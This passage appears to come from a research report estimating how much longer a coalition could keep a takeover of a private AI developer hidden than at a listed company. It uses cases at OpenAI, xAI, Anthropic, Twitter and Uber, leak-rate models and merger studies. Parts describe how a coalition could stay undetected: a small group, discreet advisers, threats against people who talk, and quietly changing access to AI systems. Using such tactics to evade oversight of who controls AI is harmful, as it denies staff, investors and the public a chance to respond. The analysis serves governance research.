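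If xAI had been listed and its main holders had signed consents, an information statement would have made the proposal public around 9 April 2024, about 30 days before it took effect. The public would have learned of it 503 days sooner than it did.

Losing benefit status isn't strictly a move for control, because the same people could appoint xAI's directors before and after. It is still useful evidence, because a company that rewrote its voting rights would file the same kind of document at the same office, and the public would hear just as little about it.

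### Twitter's merger into X Corp.

Twitter stopped reporting to the SEC after Musk bought it in October 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that he set up X Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and submitted a merger of Twitter into it on 15 March. Neither Musk nor Twitter announced the merger, according to Prolific North's *Twitter no longer exists*.

Twitter's merger into X Corp. became public through an unrelated lawsuit, in which the political activist Laura Loomer was suing Twitter for banning her. Rule 7.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a company in a federal case to name its parent and any publicly held company that owns 10% or more of its stock, and to update this information promptly if it changes. X Corp.'s lawyers therefore told the court that Twitter "has been merged into X Corp. and no longer exists", according to Silicon UK's *Twitter No Longer Exists,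 As X Corp Takes Over* (2023). Rappler dates the filing to 4 April and Loomer's tweet about it to 10 April.

An anonymous trader, who had 210 followers according to Prolific North, had spotted the merger separately. In a tweet also dated 4 April and reproduced by Android Central, the trader asked whether Twitter would soon be X. The first public mention therefore came 20 days after the merger filing, and wide coverage came after about 26. Hardly anyone noticed the merger in the six days in between, although anyone could have found it in a state register, a court file or a tweet.

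Rule 7.1 also applies to a private AI developer while someone is suing it in federal court. OpenAI has faced such suits for years. Under the rule, a developer would have to report a new parent company, but not that a private fund had bought 30% of the votes or that four directors had agreed to act together.

The merger left Musk in charge of Twitter, so it was not a change of control either. But it mattered to the minority investors who had kept stakes in the company, because it moved Twitter from Delaware to Nevada, where directors have more protection from shareholder lawsuits. At a listed company, those investors would have received a proxy statement or an information statement before the merger took effect.

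### The fund in Sam Altman's name

On 26 May 2021 OpenAI announced the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $100 million fund to invest in AI start-ups. Outsiders reasonably assumed that OpenAI owned it. On 15 February 2024 Axios reported that Altman did. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to get started, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. If Altman had owned the fund since its launch, his ownership went unnoticed for 995 days.

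OpenAI's directors, who could have objected, also seem to have been unaware. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the fund. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that a director heard by chance at a dinner party in the summer of 2023 that the fund's profits weren't going to OpenAI's investors. The board then spent months establishing who owned it. By that account, the directors didn't know about Altman's ownership for more than two years, and the public found out some months after they did.

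A listed company must describe most dealings above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, generally in its annual proxy statement. If OpenAI had been listed, it could have argued that Altman's interest wasn't material because he stood to gain nothing. Any disclosure would have been due by about the end of April 2022, more than 21 months before the Axios story.

Altman's giving up the fund became public in only three days. An SEC filing dated 29 March 2024 recorded that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund, and Reuters reported it on 1 April. This was quick partly because investment funds have some reporting duties of their own, even if the company behind them has none, but more because reporters now had a reason to look.

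### Anthropic's disclosures, from the trust to the prospectus

Anthropic disclosed its Long-Term Benefit Trust fairly early but left out details that determined how strong the trust was. In September 2023 it explained that the trust would gradually gain the right to elect most of the board, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It didn't say how large that majority had to be. The figures were in the company's charter. In June 2024, nine months after the announcement, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman ordered a copy from Delaware and published them.

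The founders' voting power came out in stages during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the public learned | How | Days since the confidential draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic had submitted a draft S-1 | Company notice | 0 |
| 19 August | The founders were to get shares with extra votes | Leak | 79 |
| 24 September | The seven founders would have 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve this | Leak | 115 |
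| 28 September | Founder LLC would hold the votes in a single share and decide by majority | Leaked copy of the filing | 119 |
| 26 October | The full rules | Public S-1 | 147 |

The Anthropic notice of 1 June gave no information about control, so professional analysts had to guess. PitchBook (2026) said the S-1 would resolve "binary unknowns" including whether founders would have control through special shares and whether the trust would keep its status. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct the document from public records, contrasted Anthropic with technology companies that ask investors to accept founders with extra votes, but Anthropic turned out to be asking for that too.

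The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* first reported in August that Anthropic was preparing supervoting shares for its founders, citing two people familiar with the matter. It said the shares would protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report, carried the news on 19 August. The same day, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*, noted that chief executive Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Giving him and six colleagues a majority of the general vote would therefore be a large change in who controls it.

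Anthropic's co-founders needed other shareholders to approve their plan for voting control, which made it hard to keep quiet. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking for that approval. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary, adds that employees would get a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some issues. The shareholders Anthropic asked therefore knew about the plan by September at the latest.

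#### What only the prospectus revealed

The leaks gave the public the main fact but made the trust look stronger than it was. In September, The Straits Times reported from the leaked copy that the trust would elect four of the seven directors. Head Topics later reported that the founders would likely have a veto over one of those four. Anyone relying on the September reports would have thought the trust could form a board majority without the founders' consent.

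The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, lists Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee and the later staggered board among the new details. According to the filing, if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The safety and risk committee had two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

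The employees' shares also looked more important once their terms were public. The September reports had described them only as a tie-breaker. From the full text, thezvi worked out the shares' role in overruling the trust, and Protos noticed that Benjamin Mann was not part of Founder LLC.

#### Would a listing have brought this out sooner?

If Anthropic had been listed when it sought its shareholders' approval, it would have had to file a preliminary proxy statement at least ten days before sending them the request. For a request sent on 24 September, the text would have been public by 14 September, 42 days before the S-1 appeared. If the request went out before the leak, the gap would be larger.

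But Anthropic probably couldn't have made this change if it had already been listed. Nasdaq's rules generally stop a listed company from issuing shares with extra votes that reduce the voting power of its existing public shareholders. Founders who want such shares therefore have to create them before the listing, while the company is still exempt from most forced disclosure. The prospectus then discloses what they did. Anthropic's prospectus came out 24 days before trading began, when the company had not yet issued the founders' share and planned to do so immediately before the offering closed.

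It's harder to say when the founders first agreed on the plan. They had done so by August, and possibly before June. Anthropic also had to publish its earlier confidential drafts, and the founders must have agreed by the date of the first draft that includes their share. It is unconfirmed whether the June draft includes it.

### Two chief executives removed in the open

The cases that best fit the definition of a control move became public fastest. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman and removed its president, Greg Brockman, as board chair. By Brockman's account, Altman joined a video call at noon and learned that he had been dismissed. Brockman got his own call at 12:23, and OpenAI published the news at around the same time.

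Planning had taken longer. Toner said in the 2024 interview that the decisive conversations with executives took place in October and that the four directors told almost no one except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to fight if he found out. If they reached their first agreement during October, the hidden window lasted between 17 and 47 days. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. That year doesn't count towards the window because one person's private wish isn't an agreement, but the window's length depends heavily on the starting point chosen.

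A listed company would have had until Friday 24 November to file a Form 8-K, allowing for Thanksgiving. OpenAI announced on the night of 21 November that Altman would return, so the contest was largely over before that deadline. OpenAI's private status made no difference to reporting time in this case.

Something similar had happened at Uber while it was still private. On 20 June 2017, five large investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, demanded in a letter that chief executive Travis Kalanick resign. Two Benchmark partners delivered the letter to him in Chicago. He agreed that day, and the *New York Times* reported it that night. The investors held about 40% of the votes, so at a listed company they would have had to disclose their pact in a Schedule 13D within ten days under the rule of the time. If they agreed on the letter less than ten days before delivering it, Kalanick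 agreed to resign before that filing would have been due.

In a slower case, also at Uber, shareholders agreed in June 2016 to add three seats to the board and let Kalanick fill them. Benchmark sued him over this on 10 August 2017, saying he had obtained its consent by concealing serious problems at the company. The complaint gave the public a detailed account of the change about 14 months after it happened, though some outsiders may have known of the seats earlier. Benchmark had known about the seats from the start because it had voted for them, but it said it lacked information that would have made it refuse.

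### The dates compared

The last column assumes that a listed company took the same step with the same holders.

| Case | Act | First public knowledge | How it came out | Time between | What a listed company would have owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman owns the OpenAI Startup Fund | Fund launched 26 May 2021 | 15 February 2024 | Axios report | Up to 995 days | Annual proxy statement, if his interest was material |
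| xAI drops its benefit status | By 9 May 2024 | 25 August 2025 | LASST found state records; CNBC reported them | 473 days | Proxy or information statement, 20 to 30 days before |
| Kalanick gains three Uber board seats | June 2016 | By 10 August 2017 | Investor's lawsuit | Up to about 14 months | Proxy or information statement, 20 to 30 days before |
| Twitter merges into X Corp. | 15 March 2023 | 4 April 2023 | Court disclosure and a trader's tweet | 20 days | Proxy or information statement, 20 to 30 days before |
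| OpenAI dismisses Altman | 17 November 2023 | Same day | Company announcement | Under an hour | Form 8-K by 24 November |
| Uber's investors force out Kalanick | 20 June 2017 | Same day | Press report | Hours | Schedule 13D from the investors within 10 days of agreeing; Form 8-K by 26 June |
| Anthropic's founders gain 50.1% of the general vote | November 2026 | By 19 August 2026 | Leak | About 3 months before the act | Proxy statement, at least 20 days before the vote; Nasdaq would probably bar the step |

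A chief executive's dismissal can't stay secret once it takes effect, because the old executive has to stop giving orders and the new one has to start. But nobody at xAI had to act differently on the day the company lost its benefit status. Nor does anyone have to when an investor gains the right to fill a board seat, which can go unused for a year. All the long gaps in the table involve changes like these, and a coalition with time to prepare might well start with one. It could rewrite the rules on who appoints directors, wait until the other shareholders had stopped paying attention, and then use its new power within hours.

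Anthropic's plan was also a quiet legal change, but it leaked early, probably because so many people had to approve it or work on it. At xAI, a few holders could do everything themselves. How long a change goes unnoticed may therefore depend more on how many people's agreement a coalition needs than on whether the company is publicly listed, although seven cases are too few to test this.

### Why the cases can't give a typical delay

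An average of these gaps would mean little, because the table includes only changes that somebody eventually discovered and thought worth reporting. It omits any charter amendment that still sits unread in a state register, which may have stayed hidden for longer than any of the changes listed.

Other biases push in the opposite direction. A company that announces a board change the same day rarely gives anyone reason to write about secrecy, so these cases include almost no prompt disclosures. Journalists also like to report what famous people do quietly. Musk and Altman account for four of the seven cases, and both have opponents with the money and motive to search records. LASST was already campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring when it looked into xAI, and it used what it found to argue that benefit status is a weak safeguard. A less prominent developer would attract fewer searches,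 so a change there could stay hidden for longer.

The long delays may also have ordinary explanations. xAI may have dropped its benefit status to avoid the yearly assessment or to suit new investors, and companies often reorganise their subsidiaries, as Musk did with Twitter. OpenAI's explanation for the fund, that it was in a hurry, is plausible. None of these changes gave anyone new command of an AI system, but they show how long a legal change can go unnoticed when few people are looking for it. A real attempt to take control might go unnoticed for longer, because the people involved would be trying to hide it, or come out sooner, because somebody would have more to lose and more reason to talk.

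The most recent cases are the most likely to be missing from the public record. If another developer changed its charter after 15 August 2025 and the news took as long to come out as it did at xAI, the public would not yet know on 1 December 2026.

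## How much longer is the hidden window at a private developer?

Private status probably gives a coalition a few extra months of secrecy when investors agree to vote together, and might give it more than a year when a few holders rewrite the charter and nobody checks. It adds almost no secrecy when a board dismisses the chief executive. It adds none when insiders take command of the AI systems by changing who has access, because a listed company usually wouldn't have to report that either.

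These figures are judgements, because there are too few known cases to average. They depend mostly on how quickly a move for control would leak if no law required anyone to report it, and a simple model shows why.

### A model of leaks and deadlines

Suppose a coalition has just carried out a control move, and leaks arrive at a constant average rate of h per month. A leak means any discovery that doesn't come from a legal duty to disclose, such as an employee talking to a reporter or a stranger searching a state register. The average wait for the first leak is 1/h months, which is about two weeks if h = 2 and ten months if h = 0.1.

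At a listed company, the law also forces disclosure T months after the act. An outside opponent learns of the move from a leak or from the filing, whichever comes first, and the average wait falls to (1 − e^(−hT))/h. The difference between the two waits is the extra time that a private company's coalition gets:

extra time = e^(−hT)/h

The term e^(−hT) is the chance that nothing has leaked by the deadline, and 1/h is the average further wait if nothing has leaked by then. That average stays the same however long the coalition has already kept quiet. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a model of the same form, calls the process memoryless.

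With a deadline of about a week (T = 0.25), private status lengthens the hidden window by 0.3 months, or nine days, for a leaky plan (h = 2) and by 9.8 months for a quiet plan (h = 0.1). All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Leaks per month (h) | Extra months if T = 0.25 | Extra months if T = 1 | Extra months if T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Almost 0 |
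| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 14.8 |

For a quiet plan, the exact deadline matters much less than whether there is one. Extending the deadline from a week to a month changes the result by less than a month when h = 0.1, while halving the leak rate adds ten months.

When the leak rate h is uncertain, putting its average into the formula can understate the expected gain. If a plan is equally likely to have h = 2 or h = 0.1, the expected gain is about five months, but the average of the two rates gives only 0.7 months. The gap is this large because nearly all the extra time comes from the quiet plans, those with h = 0.1.

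The formula also assumes that leaks are equally likely at listed and private companies. A private company has fewer analysts watching it and no daily share price that could move suspiciously, so its leak rate may be lower. The listed company's rate hardly matters when the deadline is short, because the company files within about a week. If h were 0.5 at the listed company and 0.2 at the private one, the gain would be 4.8 months, the same as if both rates were 0.2.

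Finally, the formula assumes that people obey the law. A coalition that would ignore the filing deadline gains nothing from being exempt from it, so if there is a 90% chance that the coalition would file on time and a 10% chance that it would never file, the gain falls by a tenth.

### How fast do secrets leak?

No one appears to have measured leak rates for attempts to take control of AI developers. Company mergers are the best substitute, because boards and their advisers also plan them in secret and later describe the process in public documents.

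Liu and Officer (2019), in *Inside the “Black Box” of Private Merger Negotiations*, read those documents for 1,324 completed purchases of listed companies announced between 1994 and 2016. The time from the decision to seek a deal to the first public announcement averaged 199 days when several bidders took part and 134 when the seller dealt mainly with one, according to the summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations*. The two kinds of sale were about equally common, so the overall average was roughly 167 days, or five and a half months.

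The consultancy H/Advisors (2026) found that 42% of US deals worth at least $1 billion in 2025 leaked to the media before the companies announced them. If 42% of secrets leak within five and a half months, h is about 0.1 a month. This figure is rough because it combines two samples, one of which is old and includes much smaller deals.

Other figures give different rates. Half of the technology deals in the 2025 data leaked, which implies h of about 0.13. H/Advisors Abernathy's *When Deals Spring a Leak* (2025) reports that 31% of deals above $1 billion leaked in 2024, but 64% of those above $10 billion did. The 64% figure implies h near 0.19. Any struggle over OpenAI or Anthropic would be at least as interesting to reporters as a $10 billion merger.

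SS&C Intralinks, which sells secure document storage to dealmakers, gives a much lower estimate. Working with Bayes Business School in London, it found that only 9.5% of deals worldwide leaked in 2024, which would put h near 0.02. Its data include many smaller deals, and its method also differs. SS&C Intralinks' *2020 M&A Leaks Report* (2020) identifies leaks from unusual trading in the target's shares before the announcement. This method can miss a press report that didn't move the price, and it can't be used for a company whose shares don't trade.

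Mergers may leak for reasons that wouldn't apply to a coalition. SS&C Intralinks notes that parties sometimes release details on purpose to influence the price, and a coalition planning to remove colleagues would have no such motive. But counting only announced deals leaves out those that failed because of a leak. *M&A rumors about unlisted firms* (Alperovych, Cumming and Groh, 2021) examines 68,044 completed or abandoned deals for unlisted companies and concludes that rumours tend to make deals fail. The true leak rate for such deals is therefore probably higher than a count of announced ones suggests.

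There is less evidence on leadership changes. At Fortune 500 companies, the next chief executive's name seems to have leaked before nearly a quarter of changes, judging by internet searches for it. If the planning took three months, which is a guess, the leak rate would again be about 0.09 a month. Most of those changes were presumably ordinary successions in which nobody was trying to hide the plan from half the board.

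Reporters watch the AI developers unusually closely, and OpenAI announced its confidential draft because it expected a leak. Anthropic's plan for founder control leaked 79 days after the company announced its draft, which suggests a rate of about 0.4 leaks a month if the plan already existed on the day of the announcement. xAI's change of legal status went unreported for 473 days, which suggests a rate of about 0.06 a month. Each rate is based on a single interval, which is very weak evidence, but the two are consistent with a quiet legal change leaking more slowly than a plan that needs many people's approval.

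### Why the number of people matters

The physicist David Robert Grimes modeled whether large conspiracies could stay secret. In his model, each person who knows the secret has a small chance p of exposing it in a given year, and a group of N people has a yearly exposure rate of 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a small group, this is approximately Np, so doubling the number of people roughly halves the average time before exposure.

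*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates p, the chance per person per year of exposing a secret, from three exposed scandals. For the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the estimate was about 4 in a million. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 staff knew and that the secret lasted six years. The highest estimate, about 245 in a million, came from the scandal over flawed forensic work at the FBI. At that rate, a coalition of ten could expect to keep its secret for about 400 years.

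That is not a reliable guide to a boardroom, because Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew, to make p as low as possible, and left out discovery by outsiders. The useful part of his model is how the rate of exposure grows with the size of the group.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it each month, and a listed company must disclose it within a week. On average, a secret known to five people would stay hidden almost 20 months longer at a private company than at the listed one. The difference would be about five months for a secret known to 20 people and nine days for one known to 200. The 1% is illustrative. The chance might be lower for someone paid to work on a friendly merger, and much higher for an employee asked to help lock colleagues out of a model.

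A coalition can also bring people in late. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adjusts his formula for groups whose size varies by adding up the risk over each period. If five people plan for three months and 45 more join for a final week, the chance of a leak before the act is about 24% at the same 1% rate. The final week adds almost as much risk as the three months before it. Merger leaks also come later than a constant rate would predict. At a constant rate, they would come about 90 days before the announcement on average, but H/Advisors put the average at 52 days in 2024 and 72 in 2025.

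The risk of a leak depends on who knows about a deal as well as how many people know. *Do Financial Advisors Matter for M&A Leakage?*, which covers US deals announced between 1990 and 2013, found that unusual share price movements before an announcement varied systematically with the adviser. A coalition that hires a discreet bank and one small law firm can probably reduce its risk of a leak without excluding anyone whose vote it needs.

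### A leak is less dependable than a filing

A coalition with h = 0.1 has a 55% chance of staying undetected for six months and a 30% chance of staying undetected for a year. A filing duty removes nearly all of that uncertainty for anyone who complies. The coalition can reduce leaks by keeping the group small or threatening people who talk, but it can delay a required filing only by breaking the law or arguing that the rule doesn't apply.

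Filings also give an opponent reliable information to act on. A Schedule 13D names the group's members and states their plans, and false statements in it can lead to a lawsuit. A leak may come from one person who knows only part of the plan or wants to damage somebody. Ahern and Sosyura, in *Rumor Has It*, found that the accuracy of merger rumours depended on the journalist's experience and knowledge of the industry, and that less accurate stories tended to feature well-known firms. The large AI developers are among the best-known firms, so a director who reads that colleagues are plotting may reasonably doubt it.

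Leaks, however, can come during planning, months before any filing is due, and they can reveal a motive that a carefully written filing conceals.

### Duties to give notice before the act

When a listed company must give notice in advance, as it must for a charter amendment, the formula counts from the day that notice would be due. If nothing has leaked by then, a coalition at a private company that never has to give notice stays hidden for another 1/h months on average.

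Whether opponents hear in time matters more. If a listed company would have to publish an amendment a month before it takes effect, opponents will almost certainly have that month to respond. At a private company, they learn of the amendment beforehand only if the plan leaks. The chance of a leak during the month is about 10% when h = 0.1, 39% when h = 0.5 and 86% when h = 2. A coalition at a private company whose plan is unlikely to leak will therefore usually finish before anyone can ask a court to stop it.

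### Estimates for six moves

The ranges below estimate the average extra time across coalitions that attempt each move at a private American developer. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the true average is to fall within the range.

| Move | Listed company's deadline | Likeliest route to discovery at a private developer | Extra hidden time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a stake above 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% | The company's own share records, or the press | 0 to 3 months | 60% |
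| Voting pact covering more than 5% | 5 business days after the agreement | A member talks, or the group uses its votes | 1 to 6 months | 60% |
| Removing the chief executive | 4 business days after the removal | Notice of the board meeting, or the announcement | Less than a week | 90% |
| Amending the charter: other voting holders | 20 to 30 days before it takes effect | Notice after written consent | 1 to 2 months | 65% |
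| Amending the charter: staff and the public | 20 to 30 days before it takes effect | A leak, or a search of state records | 6 to 18 months | 50% |
| Capturing a special share or trust | From 4 business days to the next annual proxy statement, or none | A trustee, founder or director talks | 0 to 6 months | 50% |
| Taking operational control of the AI systems | Usually none | An employee notices | None | 85% |

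#### Buying a stake

A 5% stake in OpenAI would cost about $43 billion at its March valuation, and a purchase that large is hard to hide. A private company keeps its own register of shareholders and often has to approve share transfers. If its officers aren't in the coalition, they should learn of the purchase by the time it closes, and in that case private ownership doesn't lengthen the hidden window.

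The gap is longer when an investor buys into a fund that already owns the shares, because the name on the register doesn't change. If h were 0.3 for such a purchase, the extra time would be about three months. The confidential antitrust filing wouldn't help the public much, since the FTC announces only its decisions to end the waiting period early, according to an archived 2009 copy of its *Reporter Resources*.

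Heavy buying can also push up a listed company's share price, which makes it harder to buy quietly. At Anthropic, the co-founders and holders of more than 0.5% can't sell for up to 365 days after the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). So for now, anyone building a large stake would have to buy most of it from smaller holders in the open market.

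#### A voting pact among investors

Private status makes the most consistent difference here. At a listed company, the disclosure period starts when investors make the agreement, whereas investors in a private company can keep theirs secret until they are ready to vote. Because the vote ends the secrecy, the basic formula overstates the extra hidden time. If they plan to act S months after agreeing, the extra time is (e^(−hT) − e^(−hS))/h.

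With h = 0.1 and a deadline of about a week, the hidden window is 2.3 months longer at a private developer if the investors use their pact after three months, and 6.7 months longer if they use it after a year. The estimate starts at one month because investors in a listed company can keep their talks noncommittal for a while, or file late. A pact covering 5% or less requires no Schedule 13D at a listed or a private company, so private ownership doesn't lengthen its hidden window.

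#### Removing the chief executive

Once a dismissal takes effect, the news gets out within hours or days whether or not a filing is due. Even if leaks occurred at an average rate of only one a day, a four-day filing deadline would shorten the average wait for the news by less than half an hour. Directors outside the coalition get notice of the meeting at both public and private companies.

Private status can still keep the planning hidden for longer if large shareholders are behind the removal. The extra time then comes from their pact, so the estimate for a voting pact applies.

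#### Amending the charter

How much longer the window lasts depends heavily on who could oppose the amendment. If a private Delaware company acts by written consent and notifies the other voting holders two weeks afterward, those holders learn of the amendment roughly six weeks later than they would at a listed company. The delay is shorter if the company holds a meeting instead.

Staff and investors without votes have no right to that notice. They find out only if there is a leak or somebody checks the state's records, and a discovery rate between about 0.06 and 0.17 a month gives the range of 6 to 18 months. If everyone who can vote has joined the coalition, the same range applies to its whole hidden window. Confidence in this range is low because the upper end is based largely on xAI.

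#### Capturing a special share or trust

Private ownership adds no hidden time when a listed company would file nothing either, as is probably the case for a pact among Anthropic's founders or trustees about their special shares. If the special share passes to a new owner, a listed company would have to report a change of control within four business days, while a quiet transfer at a private company could stay hidden for nine months longer or more.

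Other changes would appear only in a listed company's next annual proxy statement, on average about six months later. The hidden window at a private developer is then 5.5 months longer if h = 0.1 and 1.5 months longer if h = 0.2. These bodies are small, so leaks may be rare, but each member has a good chance of noticing what the others are doing. The range covers these possibilities, but the difference could well be larger for a transfer of the share itself.

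#### Taking operational control of the AI systems

If a chief executive and two engineers change the permissions on a model, neither a listed company nor a private one has a filing deadline, so the formula doesn't apply. The average wait is 1/h at both, and private ownership doesn't lengthen it. But if each of the three has a 1% chance of leaking in a given month, the wait would still average almost three years at either company, unless someone else noticed the change.

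The remaining 15% of doubt covers cases where a listed company would have to report something related, such as a material contract for computing power or a theft of the weights. Staff at listed and private companies might also differ in how quickly they speak up, but no evidence here shows which would be quicker.

### Plans that combine several moves

A coalition will often need more than one of these moves, but the total extra time isn't the sum of the extra time for each. The hidden window ends at the first discovery, so how much longer it lasts at a private developer usually depends on the first filing in the sequence.

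Suppose investors with 8% of a company's votes agree with other insiders on 2 March 2026 to amend the charter and dismiss the chief executive, and do both on 1 June. If the company were listed, the investors would have to report their pact and its purpose by 9 March. At a private company with no leak and no advance notice, other shareholders would learn from the dismissal on 1 June, 84 days after that deadline. The charter amendment alone might have gone unread for a year, but the dismissal gives everyone a reason to look for it. If the coalition amended the charter in June but left the chief executive in place until the following spring, the amendment could go unnoticed for most of that year.

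## Does earlier exposure make a coalition more likely to fail?

A few extra months of secrecy matter only if opponents could have used the time. Earlier exposure probably makes a coalition more likely to fail while it still needs someone else's vote, shares or signature. It makes much less difference once the coalition has a majority. No known study measures the size of the effect. The best evidence comes from hedge funds that target listed companies, and these funds usually want far less than control of an AI developer.

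### What opponents can do with a warning

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. Three days later, one of the four, Ilya Sutskever, said he regretted his part in it and signed a staff letter calling on the board to resign. If Altman had heard of the plan a week earlier and won Sutskever over then, the vote would have been 3–3 and the dismissal would have failed.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed that letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft. They had no say in choosing the board, yet they helped reverse its decision within five days. In this case, a warning that came after the act was still soon enough, because the company couldn't run without the people who objected.

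Some defences take time to prepare. A shareholder has to find lawyers and gather evidence to seek an injunction, a court order that stops a move before it happens. A board that fears a hostile buyer can adopt a poison pill, which makes it very expensive for any investor to exceed a set stake.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each and a pill with a 10% trigger. Once an investor holds 10 million shares, the pill lets every other holder buy one new share at $5 for each share they own. If they all do, the company has 190 million shares, and the investor's stake falls from 10% to 5.3% and loses almost a quarter of its value. In practice hardly anyone crosses the trigger on purpose, so the pill effectively limits how large a stake an investor will build.

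A board can adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote, sometimes within a day. But a pill works only against people who don't control the board. It usually exempts stakes that investors already hold, so it does little against a coalition that has all the shares it needs. A coalition of directors could even use a pill to stop its opponents from pooling their shares. Delaware's courts set some limits on this. In 2021 they struck down a pill at the pipeline operator Williams Companies that had a 5% trigger and a very broad definition of acting together.

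### What the coalition can gain

Exposure can also attract allies. Two investors with 6% of a listed company need many more votes to replace its board, and their Schedule 13D shows every other shareholder who they are and what they want. Investors often welcome the news, and the share price jumps by about 6% on average, according to Zeng's *Do Managers Exploit Private Information about Their Firm's Investor Base?* That makes further shares more expensive, so a coalition that is still buying has a reason to delay disclosure.

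A coalition would do better still to tell only its friends about its plan. *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner* examines investors who appear to have known in advance about filings by activists, which are funds that buy into a company to change how it is run. Friendly investors who buy before a filing becomes public can profit from the price jump and later vote for the activist. In the paper's examples from one activist's campaigns, the activist won every contest for board seats, though these are selected cases and the activist might have won anyway. A coalition at a private developer can control for much longer who knows about its plan, because no filing makes the plan public.

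Publicity helps a plan only if the plan is popular, and otherwise hurts it. Coalitions that work hardest to stay hidden probably expect exposure to bring them more opponents than allies. Exposure would therefore harm them more than it harms a typical activist, who often seeks publicity.

### What happened after disclosure at listed companies

Most activist campaigns end without a vote. In *Dancing with Activists*, Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2019) collected settlement agreements between activists and companies. 3% of campaigns launched in 2000 ended in a settlement, compared with 21% of those launched in 2013. The share that led to a contested vote rose from 3% to 6%. The other 73% of the 2013 campaigns ended in neither, but they didn't necessarily fail, since a company may give an activist what it wants without signing anything.

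Companies were more likely to settle when the activist had a good chance of winning board seats in a vote. The settlements usually gave the activist seats and didn't mention the chief executive, but chief executives left more often in the years that followed. For example, the hedge fund Third Point disclosed a stake in the auction house Sotheby's in August 2013 and called for its chief executive to go. Despite months of warning, Sotheby's gave the fund three board seats the day before the shareholders were due to vote, and announced a new chief executive ten months later.

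More recent figures follow the same pattern. According to Leigh, Brownridge and Roegge's *2025 Activism Retrospective* (2026), 92% of the campaigns that won board seats in 2025 did so through settlements, and a record 32 American chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign. Activists won seats in four of the eight US contests that reached a vote in the first half of 2025, according to *Shareholder Activism* (2025), a DealLawyers.com summary of Barclays figures. Almost half of the settlements in those six months came from private talks without a prior public campaign.

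A public protest by a director can also fail. In April 2025 a Harley-Davidson director from the investment firm H Partners resigned and published a letter asking the chief executive and two other directors to step down. H Partners then urged shareholders to withhold their votes from all three. Shareholders re-elected them, although Leigh and colleagues describe the chief executive's margin as thin. He retired later that year.

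#### What low-trigger pills do

Poison pills show most clearly how boards respond to a warning. *The Rise of Anti-Activist Poison Pills* (Eldar, Kirmse and Wittry, 2026) examines 1,011 pills that American companies adopted between 2003 and 2017, focusing on those aimed at activists. These had either a 5% trigger, officially to protect a tax benefit, or a 10% trigger with a clause that counted allied investors together or counted derivatives as shares.

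To measure the threat to each company, the study used SEC records of who had viewed its filings online and matched the visitors to 429 activist hedge funds. Views by these funds rose sharply in the 90 days before a company adopted a poison pill, even when no fund went on to file a Schedule 13D. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 29 views in a quarter, was associated with a 62% higher chance that the company would adopt an anti-activist pill in the next quarter.

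The boards couldn't see these records, so they must have noticed the interest in other ways. Eldar and colleagues list private approaches from the funds, unusual trading, and firms that companies pay to watch who is buying their shares. Zeng also finds that companies' own managers buy more shares just before a Schedule 13D appears, which suggests that some of them know what is coming. A listed company's board is therefore likely to find out by the filing deadline at the latest, and many boards know sooner.

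Companies that had attracted 100 views over two quarters and then adopted an anti-activist pill were 54% less likely to face a Schedule 13D or a contest for board seats in the next quarter than similar companies without a pill. The chance fell by one percentage point, from a little under 2%. Pills with higher triggers and no such clauses had no deterrent effect. That may explain why Cremers and colleagues, in an earlier article in the *Washington University Law Review*, treated pills as a surprising exception among defences that deter activists, since a study that groups both kinds of pill together could easily miss the effect of one.

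The 54% figure doesn't prove that the pills stopped anyone. Boards choose when to adopt a pill and funds choose when to attack, and Eldar and colleagues say their results reflect both choices. A board that adopts a pill might have fought hard even without it.

Jack in the Box, a restaurant chain, is an example of how a board can use the time. Biglari Capital built up a large stake in 2025. The board adopted a poison pill with a 12.5% trigger, and Biglari then announced two candidates for the board. The company instead made a deal with another investor, GreenWood, and appointed two independent directors. By January 2026 Biglari had withdrawn both candidates, though it kept campaigning against the chairman's re-election.

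#### Does any study isolate timing?

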